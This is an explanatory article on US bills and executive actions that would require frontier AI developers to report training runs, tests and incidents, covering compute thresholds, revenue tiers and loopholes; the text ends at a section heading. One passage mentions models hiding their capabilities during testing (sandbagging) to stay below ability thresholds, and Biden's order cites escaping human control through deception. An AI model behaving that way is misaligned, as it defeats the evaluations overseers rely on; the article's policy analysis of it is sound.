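# Congressional bills that would require frontier AI developers to report to the federal government

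## How AI training reports became a question for Congress

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed a series of bills that would require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report to the federal government. Depending on the bill, a developer would have to disclose its plans for training a new model, its safety test results or serious incidents. Some bills would also place a duty on the owners of the computers used. Congress had enacted none of them by December 6, 2026. The only such federal requirement so far came from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The Commerce Department collected information from developers under the order, and President Donald Trump ended the requirement on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

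### Training runs, operations and frontier models

The AI models these proposals cover consist mostly of numbers called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random. To set them, a developer feeds the model a vast body of text in small pieces. The model predicts what comes next, and the computers measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the predictions are good. This process is called a training run, and for the largest models it takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months.

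A training run has no single obvious end. After the first long stage, pre-training, developers keep adjusting the model's weights in later stages, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers these later stages. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly combines the computing used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning into one total.

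That total is a count of arithmetic operations. One operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the department's draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the step that chips repeat endlessly during training, as two. Engineers estimate the count for a planned pre-training run with a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs slightly more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and most of the argument over who should report has been about that number.

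The operation count appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training, using the multiplication above, once the model's size and amount of data are settled. The model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. However, the count doesn't measure those abilities directly. Better methods can produce a capable model with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold will miss some models that matter.

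"Frontier model" is a loose term for one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The set changes every few months, but a law needs a fixed definition. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used another label, "dual-use foundation model", and defined it largely by ability. Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights, worked across many contexts, and performed very well (or could with easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against such uses.

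Biden paired this test of ability with a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the test of dangerous ability from the definition, so every general-purpose model above that threshold counts as a frontier model.

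### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

A president needs authority from a statute to put a new duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which exists to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. The act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", explicitly including information for studies of the capabilities of the country's industrial base. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department.

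On October 30, 2023, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. Companies had to describe current and planned training and the physical and digital protections around it. They had to disclose who owned and who possessed each model's weights and how they protected those weights, which matters because a thief who copies the weights has the model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous or unwanted behavior.

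The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to issue the testing guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on these dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they were an AI developer, also had to report its location and computing power. The provisional threshold for a large cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

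Companies had a duty to inform the government, but the government gained no power to forbid a training run or a release. This duty took effect quickly. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

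On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to follow its survey with regular reports. It had to explain why a defense production law applies to developers of general-purpose chatbots. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could produce such models, how reliable the models were, and how well their developers protected them from attack. The bureau added that hostile states or groups might use the same models against the United States, so the results of tests for dangerous abilities also mattered to national defense.

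That last step turns a survey of industrial capacity into something close to a safety report. This reading of the statute is plausible because the wording is broad and leaves what is "necessary or appropriate" to the president's discretion. Still, the bureau was using a power that Congress had granted for another purpose to ask about AI risk. Under a statute written for AI risk, it could ask directly.

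A company or person subject to the rule would email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and on anything else relating to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters, after which it would no longer have to report.

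The reporting schedule worked better for training runs planned long in advance than for those decided on quickly. A developer that decided in March to start a very large run in September would have to report it in its April notice, and by early summer the bureau could have detailed answers about a model that did not yet exist. A developer that decided in late April and started in May would first report the run in its July notice, when training was already in progress.

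The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all large, and noted that "all or virtually all models in use" at the time fell below the threshold. It estimated that the paperwork would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. It promised to keep the answers confidential under a provision of the Defense Production Act that bars publication unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm the national defense. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

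### Revocation

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau never issued a final rule. The Republican Party's platform that year had promised to repeal Biden's order, Executive Order 14110. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Trump also told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

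The duty to report ended that day because the Commerce Department was no longer under instruction to use its delegated power. This did not require a vote in Congress or a successful lawsuit by a company. The Defense Production Act did not change, and the department kept its power, so a later president could rely on the same clause to ask for the same reports.

Executive branch policy has kept changing since. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily disclose "covered frontier models" to the government before public release (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The order stops short of licensing or requiring advance clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their December 4 newsletter, *The strongest AI bills yet*,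 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They treated approval before release as in effect the administration's current approach. A company planning a two-year project cannot rely on any of these arrangements lasting that long.

A statute lasts until Congress amends or repeals it, unless Congress writes in an end date or a court strikes it down. A reporting statute would bind the companies and the agency whether or not the president supported it, and no president could abolish the whole duty alone. An administration could still enforce the law weakly, and Congress often leaves details to the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, a Commerce official could raise the operation threshold by regulation.

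### How a bill becomes law, and what Congress has before it

A bill begins when a member of Congress files it, and it receives a number beginning with "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate. The chamber then refers it to one or more committees with authority over its subject. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, or it may do nothing, which is how most bills end. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to agree to end debate first. The two chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it into law or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that doesn't finish this process within a single two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsor has to file it again.

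Much of the activity has taken place before the first of these steps, through frameworks and discussion drafts, which Congress cannot vote on. A framework states principles without legal text, while a discussion draft has legal text that nobody has filed. LawAI, a legal research organization, explains that discussion drafts are meant to draw comments from interested parties.

Several proposals are successive versions of the same idea. In April 2024 four senators sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and invited public responses by May 17, as the Office of Sen. Jack Reed announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. By December they had a fifth sponsor and had introduced a bill, S. 5616, which the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan presented in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.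 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in September 2023 and introduced a narrower evaluation bill two years later, as Axios reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's office listed four more supporters, two from each party, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The same six members later turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By December, Trahan had a revised version. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

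The SAFE AI Act went from outline to draft text faster than the other bills. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on November 19, and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers only a small share of them, the twelve main proposals on frontier developers and the reporting of AI risks. Seven of the twelve date from June 2026 or later.

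| Proposal | Date | Form and sponsors | Status on December 6, 2026 | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Framework; Sens. Blumenthal (D-CT), Hawley (R-MO) | Never filed as a bill | An independent body would license developers of advanced models |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | December 2023 | Introduced bill; Reps. Beyer (D-VA), Eshoo (D-CA) | Lapsed January 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure rules on training data and methods |
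| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | April 2024 | Framework; Sens. Romney (R-UT), Reed (D-RI), Moran (R-KS), King (I-ME) | Led to S. 5616 | Federal oversight of frontier models against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | December 2024 | Introduced bill; the same four senators and Sen. Hassan (D-NH) | Lapsed January 2025 | A Commerce Department office would review frontier models before deployment |
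| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | September 2025 | Introduced bill; Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Not enacted | Developers would submit information to an Energy Department evaluation program |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft; Reps. Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | One part became H.R. 9925 | A national framework for AI, with a three-year preemption of some state laws |
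| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Bill | Not enacted | Reporting of AI incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | July 2026; revised later in the year | Introduced bill; Obernolte, Trahan and four others. Revised version: Trahan | Original referred to two House committees; not enacted | Risk frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers |
| Senate AI Safety Board bill | September 2026 | Senate bill | Not enacted | A federal board for AI safety |
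| Senate disclosure bill | September 2026 | Senate bill | Not enacted | Disclosure by AI developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Around the start of December 2026 | Discussion draft; Reps. Beyer, Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT) | Open for discussion | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Around the start of December 2026 | Introduced bill; Sen. Schiff (D-CA) | Not enacted | A license for each advanced model before release |

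S. 5616 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended, about two weeks after Mitt Romney and his colleagues introduced it. Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, offered the bill as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill in the table still pending then will also lapse. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not yet filed it, so they can introduce it in the new Congress without losing any progress.

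## Which developers and models would have to report

The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 and the July 2026 FRONTIER Act all set the same initial threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They differ on what other criteria a model must meet, what happens when one company modifies another's model, and who may change the threshold later. By December 2026, there was also good evidence that some leading models had been trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

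### Three definitions of a covered model

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) has the narrowest definition. It covers only models that pass 10^26 operations and are available to users in the United States. The model must also be either a capable general-purpose model or one designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear technology or cyber operations.

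The clause on biology and chemistry would cover specialized scientific models only if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. Biden's order used a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under S. 5616, a developer would not have to report a model for designing viruses if training it took 10^25 operations.

The access clause causes a different problem. The bill's main purpose is to have the Commerce Department review models before deployment, and deployment means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. No outside user can reach the model before then, so on a literal reading it isn't yet a covered model when the review is due. A court would probably find a way around this, perhaps through the bill's wording "a type of artificial intelligence model". A model that a company trains and then uses only in its own offices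 is a harder case, because the company's staff are arguably users in the United States but the definition doesn't say whether they count.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, omits both extra conditions. Any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations is an "advanced artificial intelligence system", so a very large model for driving cars or forecasting weather would count. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The FRONTIER Act also refers to interstate and foreign commerce, which ties the duty to Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade. The word "owns" in S. 2938 could cover a parent company that holds the rights to a model but wrote none of its code.

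The FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models. A frontier model must have been trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, be designed for general output, and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It must also be "made available or used" in commerce. The word "used" seems to cover models that a developer runs internally and never sells, which the sponsors evidently intended. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, larger developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

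All three bills apply from the start of training. In the Senate bills, a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. None of the bills addresses a run that stops early. If a company plans for 2 × 10^26 operations but stops at 6 × 10^25, no covered model exists, and it is unclear whether the company had duties before it stopped.

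| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Kind of model | General-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber outputs | Any AI system | General-purpose |
| Access or use | Accessible to users in the United States | Developed for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce |
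| Size of developer | Any | Any | Any for basic duties; revenue and spending tests for heavier ones |
| Later training stages | Threshold applies to the "total" computing; stages not listed | Not addressed | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification count |
| Companies that modify a covered model | Covered if they fine-tune it | Covered if they "substantially" modify it | Unclear |
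| How the threshold can change | New act of Congress, after advice from Commerce | Energy Department rule plus a joint resolution of Congress | Commerce Department rule, upward only |

### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer can calculate the total before training, and an inspector who knows how many chips the company used and for how long can later check whether its figure is plausible. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, but reach only 40 percent of that speed in practice, together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 after about 145 days.

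A compute threshold suits a government that wants early warning of a training run, and it doesn't require officials to judge how dangerous a model will be. A start-up with a few hundred chips knows at once that it is exempt. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the threshold in S. 2938 as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial AI.

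Large models often use only a fraction of their weights to process each token, and the formula is then applied to that fraction rather than the total. A trillion-weight model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would have to train on 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to whether its developer must report.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model has to generate practice answers before it can learn from them. Generating takes about two operations per weight per token, and learning from the result takes about six more. Suppose a developer pre-trains a trillion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^25 operations. The model then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from them all. Learning from the answers brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and counting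 the operations used to generate them raises it to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both steps. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity of compute power" used in training but doesn't elaborate. S. 2938 has no rule on later stages, and its definition of computing power adds to the uncertainty because it covers resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models. An agency could clarify this in guidance. Until it did, a developer close to the threshold could choose the counting method that kept it below.

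### Models built from other models

Much of the industry works on models that someone else trained. If a large company releases the weights of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it for legal work with another 10^21, the start-up has added less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computing.

Under S. 5616, a start-up that fine-tunes another company's covered model is a covered developer, because the definition includes anyone who "pre-trains or fine-tunes" such a model. It would face the same requirements as the company that built the model, though the senators warn in the bill's statement of purpose against rules that bar new entrants. Under S. 2938, coverage depends on whether the start-up "substantially modifies" the system, a phrase the bill does not define.

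The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about whether the start-up is a frontier developer. Its count for a model includes the original training run plus any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". By that count, the start-up's legal model is a frontier model, and the start-up has trained it. But a frontier developer must have trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and the start-up itself used only 10^21 operations. Counting only a company's own computing seems more sensible for a small fine-tuning job, but less so if a well-funded laboratory takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model would exceed the threshold, yet neither company would be a frontier developer.

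A related gap is that the act uses the term "substantial modification" in two senses. Its counting rule uses the term for training that adds to the total, but its definition describes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue criteria for the term, which would have to work for both uses.

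None of the three definitions mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Because it has its own weights and training run, the operations used to train the stronger model don't obviously count toward its total. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model it keeps to itself, distill it into one that took 3 × 10^25, and sell only the second. The company would probably still have duties for the first model under the FRONTIER Act, because it used that model. Another company that did the distilling by buying access to the stronger model and recording its answers would have no such duties.

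### Revenue and spending tests

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, added a revenue test. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, only companies with gross revenue above $50 million could count as frontier developers. The draft put heavier duties on "large frontier developers", a category that largely followed the state laws, which set the threshold at $500 million a year.

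A revenue test spares small companies and is easy to check against audited accounts. However, a developer can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. The blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* made this objection to the draft and named Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as a company that could avoid reporting.

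Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act removed the revenue floor from the basic tier. Any company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model when deploying it, and notify the government of serious incidents. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and on "AI-related development expenditures", both totaled over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. It must also publish a risk framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department.
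- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government.

The totals cover three years, so a company would reach $50 million by averaging about $17 million a year. The test applies again on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier from one month to the next.

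Both halves of each test must be met, and this leaves part of the old gap open. Here is how four invented companies would fare:

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Result under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large frontier developer |
| Laboratory with its first product | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large frontier developer |
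| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Basic tier only |
| Laboratory with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $15 billion | No duties |

The laboratory with no product spends more than twice as much as the one above it but would have lighter duties. It would have to report a theft of its model's weights but would not have to publish a framework for preventing one.

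The spending test counts costs when a company pays or incurs them, whether its accounts expense them immediately or spread them over several years, so a company can't shrink its total by changing its bookkeeping. The costs must be "attributable to" AI development, training, security or evaluation, which leaves room for argument about chips used partly for training and partly for serving customers. The test includes all AI work, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would count its spending on self-driving software toward the $1 billion.

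The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is weaker. A company must count its affiliates' revenue and spending, but the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and adding a few words would fix it.

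### The texts of December 2026

The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act target the same class of models. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in November as a set of rules for "frontier models" and gave no operation count or revenue figure. Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim and colleagues compared all three texts in early December but gave no numerical threshold for any of them. It is unclear whether Trahan's revision keeps the July figures.

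The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act differ in which models the government would examine. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The MONITOR Act would require a license to release a model. A company that built a very capable model and kept it for its own research would face testing under the SAFE AI Act but might never need approval under the MONITOR Act.

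### Whether 10^26 still marks the frontier

When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, virtually every model in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold. The next generation of models would cross it. Since then, developers have built larger computing clusters and learned to get more capability from each operation.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the operations. For a model that needs 10^26 today, the requirement falls as follows:

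| Time | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The one-year figure corresponds, for example, to a model with 400 billion weights trained on seven trillion tokens. The rate surely varies by ability, but it would have to be far lower for a fixed threshold to keep working. If Congress chose 10^26 operations because models trained with that much computation had begun to give real help with biological weapons, a developer could build an equally helpful model a year later with less computation and not have to report it.

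However, a leading laboratory can use better methods to build a stronger model with the same amount of computing, instead of the same model with less. If the leaders always did so, their best models would stay above 10^26 operations, and the threshold would miss only the companies behind them. The government would lose reports from those companies but would still hear about each new level of ability when it first appeared.

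On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders estimating which models a bill would cover are likely to overstate its reach.

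Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and "most" means that some Claude models may exceed the threshold. But Anthropic has the training records, and in late 2026 it offered some of the strongest publicly available models. A threshold that misses most of a leading developer's releases isn't working as intended.

S. 5616 and S. 2938 would not cover those models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single model above the line makes its developer a frontier developer, but the duties still apply model by model. The published framework has to cover "each frontier model", and a theft of weights is reportable only if the weights belong to a frontier model. A company could be in the top tier because of one very large model and have no duty to report the theft of a more capable model below the line. The act also counts the training a model inherits from its predecessor, which might put a few models over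 the line if Kaplan counted more narrowly.

### Who can move the line

If 10^26 is already too high, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold in S. 5616. The bill's definition of a covered model applies "except as provided" in a clause headed "Alternate definition", but that clause only requires the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. The recommendations must be based on models' ability to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

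S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy write a new definition by rule. The rule takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law, which requires the same steps in both chambers and by the president as a bill. Congress would have a finished text to vote on, which might save some time. But the bill sets no deadline for the vote and does not protect the resolution from delay in the Senate. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a two-year delay would make the threshold 36 times too high.

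The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three bills that would let an official change its thresholds without Congress. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the operation, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result.

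The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" a threshold, but no clause allows the Under Secretary to lower one. Yet the same subsection requires the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, which is a reason to lower the operation count. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a weapon, he or she would have no power to cover them.

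There are two reasonable arguments for allowing officials to raise the threshold but not lower it. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford any given number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually covers firms that are nowhere near the frontier. An official who could lower the threshold could also put new companies under regulation without a vote in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, raised the first concern in October 2026 about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating on Capitol Hill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations and wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

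These calculations partly support Sacks. At the speeds used above, 2,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 145 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $17 million, which many start-ups could afford. But the lower threshold would soon be outdated too, because efficiency gains of sixfold a year would offset a tenfold reduction in about 15 months. A fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary companies while missing more and more capable models, and moving it in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

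A lower threshold does not by itself make a bill strong, because what a covered company must do matters at least as much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Other ways to draw the line

A model's measured ability is closest to what Congress cares about, and Biden's order used it in its main definition. Some later proposals take a similar approach. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, opens with a provision for the "designation of covered models". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal science, defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, similar to the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction,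 cyberattacks and loss of control, and riskier models would need stronger protections.

The framework also acknowledges that no such scale exists for AI today. Even if one did, a test of ability couldn't trigger a report on a planned training run. Testers can also miss abilities that users later find with better prompts or tools, and a model may perform below its real level during testing. S. 2938 lists "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as a form of scheming behavior that the bill's evaluation program should look for. A model that did this well could stay below a threshold based on test scores.

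Text-prediction loss, a newer candidate, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits on AI ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure. Unlike an operation count, loss accounts for better algorithms. If a developer produces the same model with a sixth of the computing, its loss stays the same even though the operation count is lower. Developers can also forecast loss fairly well from smaller training runs.

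Kaplan argued in reply that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The last point is a serious one for a reporting law because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A legal threshold would also need an official set of test texts, which the government would have to keep secret and replace regularly so that nobody could train on them.

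Research spending is a less precise measure than any of these, but it can identify developers that train leading models with less computation. Efficient methods come out of expensive research, so a laboratory that trains a leading model with 8 × 10^25 operations has probably spent billions of dollars finding out how. The FRONTIER Act already defines research spending and sets a threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, but this threshold matters only for companies that have also passed 10^26 operations. If passing either threshold were enough, the efficient laboratory in the table above would have to report, and so would a laboratory with no revenue, while the start-ups Sacks worries about would stay exempt. The definition of a frontier model would also have to change, since the duties attach to models. A small team that copied a dangerous model cheaply would still not have to report.

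## What developers would report about training and finished models

A developer plans a frontier model, trains it, often has its own staff use it, and then releases it as a product. The bills would require developers to report to the government at different points in this sequence, and most focus on the end.

A hypothetical laboratory with $2 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months decides in January 2028 to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It starts on April 1 with 40,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and finishes pre-training about 145 days later, in late August. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning last until the end of November. Staff begin using the model for their own research in December, and the laboratory releases it in March 2029.

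The table shows how four introduced bills would apply to this model, assuming that each is in force and the agencies have written their rules. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, which Reps. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs filed in March 2026 under the same name as Beyer's lapsed 2023 bill.

| Stage | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
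|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, from January 2028 | No notice | Information on request, once the company takes steps to start training | No notice of the run; company registration and safety framework already in place | Nothing |
| Training, April to November | Reports on red-teaming and cybersecurity | Code, data, weights and design details on request | Nothing routine about the run | Nothing |
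| Internal use, from December | Nothing further | The same materials on request | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing |
| Release, March 2029 | Test results and written notice beforehand | The same materials on request | Public report on the model, at or before release | Public disclosures, with a filing to the Federal Trade Commission |

### Notice before a training run

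None of these four bills requires a developer to tell the government that it is about to train a model. The April 2024 Senate framework would have required developers to notify the oversight body when they were developing a frontier model and before they started a training run. Sen. Jack Reed's office did not mention this advance notice when it announced the framework as a plan for federal oversight of frontier hardware, development and deployment.

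Eight months later the same senators, now with Maggie Hassan, left that duty out of their bill. S. 5616, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, covers a company from its first steps toward a training run but doesn't require a report at that point. The bill requires written notification about a model only from a person "seeking to deploy" it.

The Secretary of Commerce could partly fill this gap, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for the developer's reports by regulation. The red-teaming standards would also cover how a company selects and processes training data, which it does before training begins. An early deadline for reporting on that work would reveal that a training run was coming, but the bill leaves the timing to the Secretary's discretion.

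S. 2938 would cover developers just as early, and the Energy Department could then request detailed information about the training. But the department would have to know which company to ask. The company would have no duty to announce itself, so in January 2028 it could wait for the department to contact it. Officials could send a standing request to every company likely to train a frontier model, as the Commerce Department did with its survey in January 2024. That would work well for established companies but badly for a new one.

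Advance notice would give the government time to get ready, though it would reveal little about what a model will be able to do, because nobody would know that yet. An agency that knew in January 2028 about a very large training run could hire biologists, prepare tests and check the company's security before there was anything worth stealing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first routine document about this particular model would reach the Commerce Department about a year after the decision to train it.

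### Reports during development under S. 5616

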